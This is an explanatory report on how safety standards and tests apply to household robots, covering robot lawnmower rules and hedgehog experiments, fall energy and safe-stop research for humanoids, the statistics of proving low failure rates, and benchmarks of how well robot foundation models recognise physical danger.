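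Engineers usually handle such problems by narrowing the conditions in which a machine may operate. Lee objected that this would defeat the purpose of a household humanoid. Children, visitors, pets, clutter and frail residents are normal in a home, so a household robot has to be safe around them.

Lee also asked who decides what is normal. A robot designed for people who walk at a certain speed treats somebody's walk as the baseline, and a committee that accepts a certain level of risk makes a value judgement. According to IEEE Spectrum, Lee complained that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the working groups. The evidence about who negotiated the first edition supports this complaint.

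Members of Working Group 2 recognize the problem. Paul Yu of Intertek wrote in February 2026 that a service robot has to cope with running children, slow-walking older people and people who touch it out of curiosity, and remain safe even when someone interacts with it "incorrectly". The disagreement is about whether the standard turns this aim into a requirement that a robot can fail.

According to Lee, "no current standard fully converts that knowledge into enforceable rules" for robots that act by themselves at home. The magazine's introduction goes too far in saying that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. Most hazard clauses in the 2024 draft, including those on autonomous decisions and on people's awareness of the robot, end with a part on verification and validation. The absence of enforcement is also a strange complaint about an ISO standard, since only governments,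 courts and buyers can enforce one.

Lee is more convincing on the narrower point that a duty to verify is weak if the manufacturer also chooses the test and the pass mark. One company might test its robot with ten young employees and another with frail people in their eighties, and both could report success.

### Could anyone test for social harm?

ISO's drafting rules allow only requirements that someone can verify, which gives defenders of a narrower standard a good reply to demands that it cover every social harm. A clause saying that a robot "shall not make its owner emotionally dependent" could not be verified. Experts have no agreed measure of dependence on a robot, it may take months to develop, and the same robot may isolate one owner and help another make friends. A laboratory could not reliably test for it before the robot went on sale, so a certificate of compliance would mislead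 the buyer.

The committee has less research to draw on for these hazards than for collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety. Cybersecurity, standards and ethical questions received less attention.

The reply is a good argument against a clause on emotional dependence, but it does not justify leaving out every hazard except collisions. An inspector can check whether a light comes on when a remote operator is watching, whether the owner can refuse the connection, and whether deleted videos are actually erased. A standard can also require the company to say how long it will keep the servers running.

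A laboratory could also partly test Lee's hallway problem. It could ask 50 older people, some using walking frames and all wearing a safety harness, to pass the robot in a narrow corridor, and count how often anyone stumbles or has to step back. The test would not cover every home, and a learned policy might behave differently after an update, but it would expose problems in some robots that pass every test with a dummy. The committee would then have to decide how many stumbles are acceptable and whether the people most likely to fall should help set the limit.

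## Have standards made robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners safe?

Robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners have been used in private homes for years, so outsiders have had time to check whether the standards for them work. The lawnmower is the better test case because it drives itself, with spinning blades, around gardens where children play. Its standard also contains the concrete values and tests with clear pass criteria that Panasonic's engineers found lacking in ISO 13482.

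### Why IEC wrote the rules

ISO assigns its robot standards to one committee, but IEC assigns each robot to the committee for that kind of product, as euRobotics explained in 2016. IEC's committee on motor-operated tools, TC 116, therefore wrote the safety standard for robot mowers, IEC 60335-2-107. Its committee on household appliance performance, TC 59, took on cleaning robots. ISO's working group on service robots set up links with IEC because IEC had already begun this work.

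TC 116 could adapt the safety requirements it already had for ordinary electric mowers. But someone pushing a mower usually works in daylight and can stop for an animal in the grass. A robot mower runs without that person, and some owners let it run after dark.

IEC published the first edition in 2012 and a second in 2017. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, adapted the first edition to fit the EU's Machinery Directive and published the result in 2015 as EN 50636-2-107. The British committee voted against it because it thought the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates was "excessive", according to the foreword to BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015). BSI still had to publish the text as a British Standard and could only add a note about the objection.

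### Blades, bumpers and artificial feet

CENELEC amended the European standard in 2021. The amended text, in SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition, includes these requirements:

| Event | What the mower must do |
|---|---|
| The lift or tilt sensor activates | Stop the blades within 2 seconds |
| The mower bumps into something | Stop driving forward, then move away in another direction; stop the blades if it has not got clear within 3 seconds |
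| It loses the signal that marks the edge of the lawn | Move no more than 1 metre and stop the blades within 5 seconds |
| Someone presses the stop button | Stop all moving parts, and restart only after a deliberate step such as entering a code |

Testers also introduce electronic faults one at a time and repeat some of the checks. For example, a faulty mower that loses the boundary signal may take up to twice as long to stop.

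The rule for bumps requires the mower to stop driving before its blades reach whatever it has hit. The time it has to stop is t = D ÷ v, where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point the blade tips reach and v is the mower's speed. If the blades start 15 centimetres behind the front edge and the mower travels at 0.5 metres per second, it has 0.3 seconds.

The standard also limits the mower's force on anything it hits to 260 newtons for the first half-second and 130 newtons after that. A note refers to ISO/TS 15066, so these limits are probably based on data from adults. The mower's kinetic energy in a collision may not exceed 5 joules, which a 10-kilogram mower reaches at 1 metre per second. A 30-kilogram household robot moving at 0.8 metres per second carries 9.6 joules, almost twice the limit, and it may hit someone well above the ankle.

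A manufacturer may use a non-contact sensor to slow the mower before a collision. Testers check this sensor with a cylinder 7 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres tall, coloured to match the background. Like the dark cylinders used to test industrial trucks, this cylinder is hard to detect but does not closely resemble a toddler.

To check whether the blades could reach a person's foot, testers use artificial ones. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), an amendment to the international standard, describes three tests:

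| Artificial foot | State of the mower | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Not running | The tester pushes the foot under the cover from all sides with up to 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. It must not reach the path of the blades |
| Standing child | Not running | The same, with a child's foot |
| Kneeling child | Mowing by itself | The tester places the foot in the mower's way in up to ten positions. The blades must not touch it while they are turning |

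The tests for an adult and a standing child check only the shape of the cover because the mower is switched off. A mower with useless sensors could pass both. The test for a kneeling child is far more realistic because the mower is running when it encounters the foot.

IEC added the standing child in 2017 and the kneeling child in February 2020. It recommended that countries wait at least three years before adopting the 2020 changes, because manufacturers and laboratories might need time to prepare.

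### What consumer testers found

In 2018, Stiftung Warentest, Germany's leading consumer testing organisation, tested eight robot lawnmowers with its own child dummies. All eight detected a standing dummy, but two drove over the feet of a crawling one, according to The Star (2018). Stiftung Warentest rated none of the mowers better than "satisfactory" overall, even though some mowed well.

IEC published the kneeling-child test less than two years later. Given the timing, consumer tests may have influenced the committee, but IEC gave no reason in the amendment's foreword, and its experts may already have been working on the test.

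Later tests found similar problems. *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest* (Jungfer, 2022) reported that many mowers cut well but that the testers criticised the danger to children and small animals. *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reported that in 2024 seven of eight mowers passed the European test for children's feet, but Stiftung Warentest marked down all eight after applying stricter tests for children's arms and feet.

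So most manufacturers can meet the standard, but a mower that meets it may still be able to hurt a child. The mower that failed was on sale anyway, so a product can reach the shops without passing. These results do not show whether mowers became safer between 2018 and 2024, because the models changed and the tests may have too.

The 2024 test also revealed a problem with newer sensors. Many mowers follow a wire around the lawn, and a tester can easily check whether a mower responds to the wire's signal. Two of the mowers used cameras instead and had to detect the edge of the grass. Both had trouble when the border was narrow, and one repeatedly drove towards the neighbour's lawn until the fence stopped it.

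Tests with dummies show what a mower can do to a foot in its path, but not how often such injuries happen. Measuring that would require hospital records that distinguish robot mowers from ordinary ones, and an estimate of how many hours the robots run. Even a low injury rate might be largely due to parents keeping their children indoors while the mower is out.

### The hedgehog experiments

European hedgehogs feed on lawns at night, and rescue centres suspected that robot mowers were injuring them. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They sent each mower straight at hedgehogs of four sizes, lying or standing in three different positions, from about 3 metres away. That made 12 tests per model and 216 in all.

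No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, including models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. None detected the smallest animals, which weighed under 200 grams, even on contact. In 36 tests the mower passed over one of these without visible injury because it fitted beneath the blades. The other 180 tests ended as follows:

| Outcome | Tests |
|---|---|
| The mower touched the hedgehog, then turned away | 107 |
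| It drove onto the hedgehog, but the blades did not break the skin | 28 |
| The blades injured the hedgehog | 45 |

The injuries ranged from small punctures to disembowelment. Seven models never caused a blade injury, while the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 caused one in eight of nine scored tests. Fixed blades caused injuries in 54% of tests, compared with 14% for pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass.

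The experiment shows what happens when a mower hits a hedgehog, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. A live hedgehog might run away, and hedgehogs can outrun many of these mowers. The comparison of blades is also weaker than it looks, because Rasmussen and colleagues treated repeated runs by the same machine as independent results, and only five of the machines had fixed blades. These statistical problems hardly affect the finding that no mower detected the animal before touching it.

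*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment on 19 models, some of which the team had tested before. One mower turned away without touching the hedgehog but drove onto it when the team repeated the test. They suspected that it had first turned away because of something in the background, such as their camera. The newer models generally did less harm. The team tested 17 of the 19 models at the headquarters of Husqvarna, a leading manufacturer, though the published results include injuries caused by mowers from several brands.

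The risk of injury was highest for hedgehogs about 7 centimetres tall, probably because larger animals set off the bumper and smaller ones fit under the blades, while those in between do neither. A crawling child's hand is also close to the ground, so the hedgehog results may be relevant to children too, although the tests weren't designed to assess that risk.

### A proposed test, and five years of waiting

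Rasmussen and colleagues proposed adding a hedgehog test to the European standard. A laboratory would use dummies of two sizes and run the mower at each one 60 times, with the dummy facing in three directions. The mower would fail if its blades injured a dummy even once. To be labeled safe for hedgehogs, it would also have to avoid driving onto the dummies.

They chose the number of runs by simulating test results for different sample sizes, and found that extra runs added much less certainty after about 50. So many runs are necessary because a mower that sometimes injures the dummy can still pass by chance. If a mower injures the dummy in 5% of collisions and each run is independent, its chance of getting through 60 runs without an injury is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If it causes an injury in only 1% of collisions, that chance rises to 55%.

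By comparison, the kneeling-child test has at most ten positions. A mower whose blades touched the foot at random in one approach out of ten would still have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing one run in each of ten positions. The proposed hedgehog test is therefore much better at catching a mower that fails only occasionally, even though both tests might end up in the same standard.

CENELEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. In May 2026, Green members of the German parliament wrote in a motion, *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), that Germany still had no standardised test of whether mowers were safe for hedgehogs. They asked the government to seek a change to EN 50636-2-107 and to make certification compulsory by 2030, nine years after the first experiment was published.

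According to the motion, a German wildlife institute recorded 370 hedgehogs with cuts between June 2022 and September 2023, and 47% of them died. Robot mowers may not have caused every case, since garden trimmers can also cut hedgehogs, but injured hedgehogs often hide, so many are never counted.

Cologne, Leipzig, Munich and other cities have acted faster than the committee by restricting the use of robot mowers at night. Ebner and colleagues point out that a city can hardly check every garden, and want manufacturers to block night mowing through software. Recent models that combine cameras with laser sensors avoid hedgehogs much better, according to the motion, so manufacturers have improved their products without waiting for a standard test.

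The long wait for a hedgehog test is mostly due to the scope of the standards. IEC had excluded environmental matters other than noise, and the European version has a similar exclusion, so a committee on power tools had little reason to count injured hedgehogs until someone else did. Technical difficulty explains little of the delay, since a laboratory can build a dummy hedgehog about as easily as a dummy foot. ISO risks repeating IEC's mistake if it drops pets from the scope of its new standard for service robots.

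### Vacuum cleaners

A robot vacuum cleaner is light and has no exposed blades, so it can do much less physical damage than a robot lawnmower. IEC's 2016 standard for "mobile household robots" sets out how to measure their performance, and euRobotics noted that it concentrates on machines with the shape and abilities of a vacuum cleaner. IEC also has safety requirements for these machines.

But many of these robots now carry cameras. Laboratory tests for electric shocks and trapped fingers would not have revealed that people would post pictures the Roombas had taken on social media.

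The mower standard works best where the committee could identify the danger in advance. A mower has one job and one especially dangerous part, so engineers can put an artificial foot in its way and check whether the blades touch it. For appliances that do more than one job, IEC requires testers to apply the relevant part of the standard to each function separately, as far as is reasonable. That rule would suit a mower that also blows leaves. It is much less useful for a household robot without a fixed list of tasks, because IEC cannot write a part for a task nobody has anticipated.

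## What if stopping the robot makes it fall?

Most machine safety relies on machines being safer when they stop. A robot lawnmower, for example, is far less dangerous once its blades have stopped. If something goes wrong, a safety system cuts the power, and the machine comes to rest in a state it can keep without energy or computation. Engineers call such machines "fail-passive", and they include factory arms with brakes and robot vacuum cleaners.

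A dynamically stable robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, even when it is standing still. If someone cuts the power, it falls. Locking the joints may not help, because a rigid robot can still tip over.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
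- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A walking humanoid cannot safely use Category 0. It can use Category 1 only if it first reaches a position it can hold without power, such as sitting. With Category 2 it can remain standing, but the safety of people nearby then depends on the balancing software continuing to work.

A safety device can itself make a robot fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a version of Digit, the American company's humanoid for warehouses and factories, that would fall if it lost communication with its external safety controller.

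### How much energy is in a fall?

A simple estimate treats the robot as a uniform rod that tips over around its feet. Its centre of mass starts at half its height and ends on the floor, so the energy released is:

E = m × g × L ÷ 2

Here m is the robot's mass, L is its height and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The top of the rod reaches the floor at a speed of √(3gL), which does not depend on the mass.

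The table below compares NEO with the average humanoid, which weighs 66 kilograms and is 1.63 metres tall according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). A falling robot may hit someone before it reaches the floor, so the table also includes a child 85 centimetres tall standing 1 metre away.

| | NEO | Average humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released by a complete fall | 247 joules | 528 joules |
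| Speed of the head when it reaches the floor | 7.0 m/s | 6.9 m/s |
| Energy released by the time the robot reaches the child | 87 joules | 186 joules |
| Speed of the part that hits the child | 3.3 m/s | 3.3 m/s |

By comparison, NEO would carry less than 10 joules if it moved into someone at 0.8 metres per second, so a fall releases much more energy. A lighter robot releases less energy when it falls, but it falls just as fast.

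These figures do not predict injuries. A real robot's knees may fold and its joints absorb some of the energy, and only part of the rest would go into the person. The harm also depends on where the robot hits the person and how hard and sharp the robot is at that point. An adult of the same size who tripped would release about as much energy as the robot, and most such accidents do not kill anyone. But an adult usually tries to avoid landing on a child, and does not have a metal shell. Prather and Keller also warn that a machine of more than 60 kilograms could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person underneath it after falling.

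### Why the IEEE group put stability first

*A Pathway Study* is the 95-page report of the IEEE humanoid study group, which Prather led. Teams wrote separate chapters on how to classify robots, how to assess their stability and how they interact with people. They reviewed existing standards and research, and used a database of more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies.

The group judged risks by use, in words rather than scores:

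| Use | The group's judgement |
|---|---|
| Outdoor delivery | The most severe combination of risks, including rough ground, traffic and cyberattacks |
| Security in public places | Among the highest barriers, because of crowds, surveillance and hacking |
| Support for older and disabled people | Among the highest stakes, because of close physical contact and emotional dependence |
| Childcare and education | Heightened ethical concerns; physical safety is "non-negotiable" |
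| General-purpose help at home | "Moderate but layered" risks, mainly privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and cluttered rooms |

Physical safety is not among the top risks for general-purpose home robots, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about trapped toddlers. A family may buy one robot for housework and also use it around a baby and a grandparent, so the risks of the other two domestic uses apply to it too.

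The group called stability the critical bottleneck because it affects almost every other safety function. A robot that stops to avoid hitting a child can still injure the child if stopping makes it fall. Many standards say a stop must not create new hazards, but a humanoid in mid-step may have to take another step or swing its arms to stay upright, and either movement could hit someone.

Performance levels are also a poor fit for balance, because a robot can fall even when every part is working, for instance if someone pushes it too hard or the floor is slippery. Prather and Keller therefore recommend also measuring how often the robot succeeds in particular conditions. Carmakers already use the standard ISO 21448 for dangers that arise without a malfunction.

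The group asked for tests in which engineers push a standing robot, walk it over uneven ground, give it loads to carry and make it fall. The engineers would record results such as the strongest push it withstands and the force of its impact. The group also wanted agreed ways for a robot to measure its own stability while working, minimum results for each setting, and rules for how a robot should behave so that its fall does not hurt anyone. It proposed that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds.

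### A standard for factories

ISO has begun work on such a standard, but only for industrial robots. ISO 25785-1 will cover legged and wheeled mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. Agility proposed it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. In the proposal, ISO said existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not cover these machines. British comments on the proposal were due by 12 April 2025.

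ISO's stage dates show that a working draft existed by 21 June 2025. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work, gives July 2025 as the start of development. According to DIN, a parallel European project began on 9 January 2026. As far as public records show, the text was still a committee draft under consultation in December 2026 and had yet to go through the enquiry and approval stages.

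The work belongs to Working Group 12 of ISO/TC 299, not the group responsible for service robots. Tech Briefs (2025) names Kevin Reese of Agility as project leader. It also lists Reese, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body, among the leaders of the American delegation. Vicentini also co-wrote the IEEE group's chapter on stability. Manufacturers are much more visible in this work than in the early work on ISO 13482. They know how their robots fall, but they will also have to pay for any test they agree to.

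ISO limits the draft to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes household robots and refers readers to other standards for them, such as ISO 13482. But according to Prather and Keller, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 tells designers to minimise instability and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. So neither document explains how to stop a two-legged robot safely in a home.

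Working Group 2 could borrow from the industrial standard once that standard is finished. Balance tests should transfer well to homes, since a push affects a robot in much the same way anywhere. Rules that rely on trained workers or marked-off areas will not transfer, because a home, unlike a factory, can't keep everyone out of the space where a robot might fall.

### Testing the whole safety chain

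Four Siemens engineers tried to find out exactly where certification fails. Their paper, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), describes a Unitree G1 humanoid carrying a one-inch cube between two stations in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the area, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side.

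The safety system had three parts:

1. **Detection.** The light curtain or an emergency stop button registers the danger.
2. **Evaluation.** A safety controller decides that the robot must stop.
3. **Reaction.** The controller sends a wireless signal to the robot, whose balancing software brings it to a standing halt.

The engineers compared the humanoid with a Siemens emergency stop system for ordinary machinery. All three parts of the Siemens system reach PL e, and the whole system has about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. It can achieve this because it reacts by simply cutting the power with two electrical switches, which the humanoid doesn't have.

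Ding and colleagues did not calculate a performance level (PL) for their own work area, but they concluded that established methods could assess its detection and evaluation, which use certified components capable of PL e. The robot's reaction has no performance level. Nobody has established how often the balancing software fails, and the computer it runs on is not safety-rated. They call this the "fail-passive gap".

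The engineers broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is a useful improvement on a robot that falls when it loses its connection, but twelve trials are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that fell in one out of five stops would still have about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of passing all twelve.

They put the longest total response to the light curtain at about 1.1 seconds, most of it the robot's own stopping time. A person walking briskly could cross the width of the work area in that time. Stopping can take longer if the robot has one foot in the air, because it has to put that foot down first. Stopping more abruptly could make it topple.

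The engineers had not measured stopping distances at different speeds or how often the system stopped the robot unnecessarily. They tentatively compared the halt to a Category 1 stop, but that kind of stop ends by cutting power, which a robot needs as long as it must keep balancing. The study is convincing about where the gap is, and a safer light curtain or controller would not close it.

A company can still truthfully advertise a high grade for part of a humanoid. According to Automation World, Digit's safety controller provides functions that meet PL d. That grade measures how reliably the functions work and does not by itself show that the robot will stay upright.

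### Can the robot predict a failed stop?

Software could warn the robot before it gets into a position from which it cannot stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this probability:

V(x) = the chance that the robot, starting from state x, reaches a stable stand without falling or hitting anything

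If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the robot begins its stop early. To train the network, the researchers recorded a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They replayed moments from these recordings in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one and noted whether the stop succeeded. They then took more samples where the network made the most mistakes, which cut the amount of data needed by over 40% with little loss of accuracy.

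In five new runs of the real robot, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, greater friction between the robot and the floor reduced the network's accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%. Friction also varies within a home, where floors can range from polished wood to thick carpet.

In the unsafe simulated cases, the robot's upper body typically hit something during the stop while its legs stayed still. Fewer than half of the unsafe cases were falls. The results are therefore better evidence about a robot working close to a conveyor than about one losing its balance.

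The evidence does not support Sun and colleagues' further claim that the monitor could satisfy SIL 2, the equivalent of PL d. They based the claim on a stricter threshold that raised the monitor's accuracy on unsafe states above 99%, but that figure came from simulation, where the same threshold misclassified 38% of safe states. SIL 2 allows one failure in a hundred demands only for safety functions that rarely have to act. This monitor runs all the time, so it needs a failure rate below one in a million hours. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, wrote more cautiously that it could reduce the risk but would not be enough for certification.

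*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, September 2026) goes further with a system that chooses between stopping the robot and letting it fall. Two networks estimate whether a stop is likely to succeed. Unless both predict success for five control steps in a row, the robot switches to damping, in which its joints resist movement as it falls.

The stopping method alone succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts that started from recorded human movements. It became much less reliable when the robot was moving at 2 to 3 metres per second. A household robot has little reason to move that fast, although 1X lists NEO's top running speed as more than twice that.

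Choosing between stopping and falling was harder. In a separate simulated test, the networks wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed and rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. Without the networks, 797 robots would have fallen while trying to stop. With them, 31 would have fallen that way and another 2,257 would have fallen in damping mode. This is an improvement only if a damped fall is much gentler. Long and colleagues used a very basic damping mode and did not test it for injury to bystanders.

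The researchers also tested the stopping method on a real G1, with 30 attempts at each of five movements. It failed at most three times on each of the three easiest movements and 28 times on the hardest. They had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred the failures from the networks' own readings, which makes the exact counts less reliable than counts from video.

### Which design suits a home?

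Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | All power goes off at once |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's motion |
| 2 | The robot curls up, which makes it smaller and covers dangerous surfaces |
| 3 | It checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position, using reserve power if it has any |
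| 4 | It always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone |

Level 4 is the best goal for a home, but to reach it a legged robot would have to position itself so that it always fell away from people, which is impossible in a narrow kitchen with a child on each side.

A wide wheeled base largely avoids the problem. If the robot's centre of mass stays above the base, it remains upright without power, so ordinary emergency stops work. The designer still has to prevent the robot from tipping when it reaches out with a heavy pan or rolls over a rug. Robots that balance on two wheels still have the problem, because they fall without power.

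Light, soft bodies reduce the harm when a robot falls. Of the humanoids Prather and Keller surveyed, only those from 1X and Clone lacked hard shells. Because NEO is light, a complete fall releases less than half the energy of the average humanoid's. Carrying a heavy load reduces that advantage.

Controlled falling is a sensible last resort. A robot that bends its knees and goes down slowly should hit less hard than one that topples stiffly, but a controlled fall requires working motors and a clear space to land in.

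Sitting or kneeling before the power goes off is more promising because the robot can then stay put without energy. In September 2026 Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). That could work well in a warehouse where people appear occasionally, but in a family kitchen the robot would spend much of the day on its knees. It would also have to check that no toddler was beneath it before kneeling.

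| Design | Near children | On stairs | With hot liquids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide wheeled base | Stays upright without power | Usually cannot climb, and must not roll over the edge | Can stop without dropping the pan |
| Light, soft body on legs | Falls with less energy | Can still fall down the flight | Can still scald someone |
| Controlled fall | Needs clear floor | Has little room to land | Spills the liquid |
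| Kneeling first | Lowers the robot, but could trap a child underneath | Has no level floor to kneel on | Brings the pan within a child's reach |

For homes with small children, a wide wheeled base with light, padded arms is the best of these designs. A legged robot should at least be light and soft, walk slowly, keep enough reserve power to kneel, and never handle boiling water.

None of the designs deals well with stairs. If NEO fell down a flight 2.6 metres high, the descent would release about 765 joules on top of the energy from toppling, though the steps would absorb some of it. Until someone can show that a legged robot very rarely falls on stairs, it should not use them while anyone is on them or at the bottom.

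## Can anyone show that a learned, general-purpose robot is safe enough?

A wide wheeled base keeps a robot from falling over, but the robot can still put a bottle of pills within a baby's reach. It can do this without any malfunction, by putting the bottle where its owner asked. To show that a household robot is safe enough, its maker needs evidence about choices like this as well as about brakes and stability.

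ISO 13482 relies on a stated intended use, a list of foreseeable hazards and a design that a laboratory can validate. All three are harder to provide for a general-purpose robot with a learned policy.

### Intended use without a list of tasks

A manufacturer can describe the intended use broadly or narrowly. "Everyday household help" accurately describes what NEO is for, but it covers too much to assess. Suppose a home has 200 objects, 50 places to put them and five kinds of bystander, from a cat to a grandparent. The instruction "put this there" then covers 50,000 combinations of object, place and bystander. At a minute each, an engineer would need about 21 working weeks to assess them all, and would have to assess new combinations for the next home because its objects would be different.

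A narrow description, such as "folds laundry and fetches drinks", gives the designer a manageable list of tasks to assess. But if the robot attempts whatever its owner asks, it is foreseeable that someone will ask it to cook, so the designer has to assess cooking too. A narrow description therefore saves work only if the robot declines other tasks. A warning in the manual is not enough, because an owner will probably still ask a robot that can hold a frying pan to cook.

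Validation has a different weakness, which is that a laboratory tests one version of the robot. If engineers change the braking software of an ordinary machine, they can usually show that the battery charger works as before, because the two are separate. In a learned policy, the same parameters contribute to many movements. Training that improves how a robot folds towels may also change how it hands over a knife.

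Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argued in *Embodied AI* that high autonomy and continuous learning challenge established ways of testing and assuring safety. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by never updating the robot, but then it could not correct dangerous mistakes.

### When every part works

A robot can mistake drain cleaner for juice even when all its parts are working. ISO covered such wrong decisions in clause 5.12 of the 2014 standard, but performance levels deal mainly with parts that break.

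Manufacturers know roughly how often a relay or a sensor fails, and they can combine these rates to estimate how often a whole safety function will fail. Duplicating a sensor lowers that estimate, but two copies of the same neural network will make the same mistake when they receive the same picture.

ISO 13849-1 also covers software errors, with rules for specifying, writing and testing safety software. These rules assume that engineers can write down what the software should do. But nobody has a complete specification of "hand things over safely" to check a large neural network against.

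Three documents from outside service robotics deal with parts of this problem:

| Document | Status | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | International Standard, 2022 | A process for finding and reducing dangers that arise without a fault | Written for road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | A way to judge whether existing functional safety methods can handle an AI system | Contains no requirements |
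| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Technical specification, still under development in September 2025 | Requirements, guidance and worked examples, in three parts | Manufacturers would still have to produce the evidence |

Engineers using ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting where a vehicle may drive itself. They look for unknown hazards through simulation and road tests until the results meet a target the company justified in advance.

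A robot maker could do the same. It might discover that its robot confuses cleaning products with drinks, and then retrain it or stop it from handling bottles. But the search for unknown situations has no obvious end for a household robot, because each new task brings its own. A car does one job, on roads with lanes, signs and mostly licensed drivers.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. For the second, engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gaps. For the third, nobody has yet found enough methods. A large learned policy that made safety decisions by itself would probably belong in the third class today. The AI's job also matters, since a network that only plans a chore needs less evidence than one that has to protect people. This is one reason engineers are interested in separate safety systems.

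### How many hours are enough?

A manufacturer could also let its robots work and count the dangerous events. Suppose these events are independent of one another and happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a robot has worked for 3,000 hours without a dangerous event, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of such events is below about one per 1,000 hours.

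Functional safety sets a much higher bar. The upper edge of PL d is one dangerous failure in a million hours, and showing a rate below that takes 3 million hours without an event:

| Number of robots | Running without pause | Running 1,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 years | 3,000 years |
| 1,000 | 125 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 30 hours | 11 days |

A single dangerous event raises the total to about 4.7 million hours. Reaching the upper edge of PL e would take ten times as long as PL d.

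This calculation borrows the PL figure as a benchmark. ISO has not set a permitted number of wrong decisions per hour, and a single number would not suit every kind of mistake. Most families would accept a broken plate far more often than once in a million hours, but would not accept a scalded toddler that often.

The formula also assumes that the robot stays the same. Google DeepMind released its robot model Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version on 10 November, 103 days later. A trial of 1,000 robots running day and night, started at the first release, would still have needed another three weeks. Evidence about the old version would still have some value, because the new one may behave the same way in most situations, but the company would have to show how much of it still applied.

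Homes also differ. If only 5% of the trial's hours came from homes with toddlers, 3 million hours would include 150,000 hours around toddlers. Even with no dangerous events, the upper bound for those homes would be one event per 50,000 hours, 20 times the PL d limit. The count also depends on somebody noticing the events. If the robot leaves pills near a baby and a parent moves them without thinking, nobody records a dangerous event.

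A large fleet accumulates hours quickly, but families bear the risk in the meantime. If the true rate of dangerous events were ten times the limit, about 30 would occur across 100,000 households during those 11 days.

### What do tests of robot models show?

Laboratories can learn faster by creating dangerous situations on purpose. Many recent tests examine foundation models, which are broadly trained networks that can be used for many tasks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark of how well such models understand physical danger. The paper also tested "constitutions", safety rules that developers write in ordinary language and place at the start of a model's instructions.

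Google DeepMind's researchers released a harder version six months later. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases many of its scenarios on injury reports from American hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from a grandmother's pill case, and the model has to identify the danger and judge what a proposed action would do.

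| Material | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | 319 | Three leading models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average, but the best accuracy in judging the effect of an action was 74% |
| Generated videos | 287 | Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last chance to prevent an injury within half a second of people's answer in 56% of videos |
| Images combined with a physical limit | 164 | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

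In the image test, a developer might tell the model that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms and ask it to point to everything the robot can lift. A model fails if it points to something too heavy. The high failure rates are worrying because the models were told the rule in plain words. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, and they are the most likely to fit inside a robot that has to react quickly.

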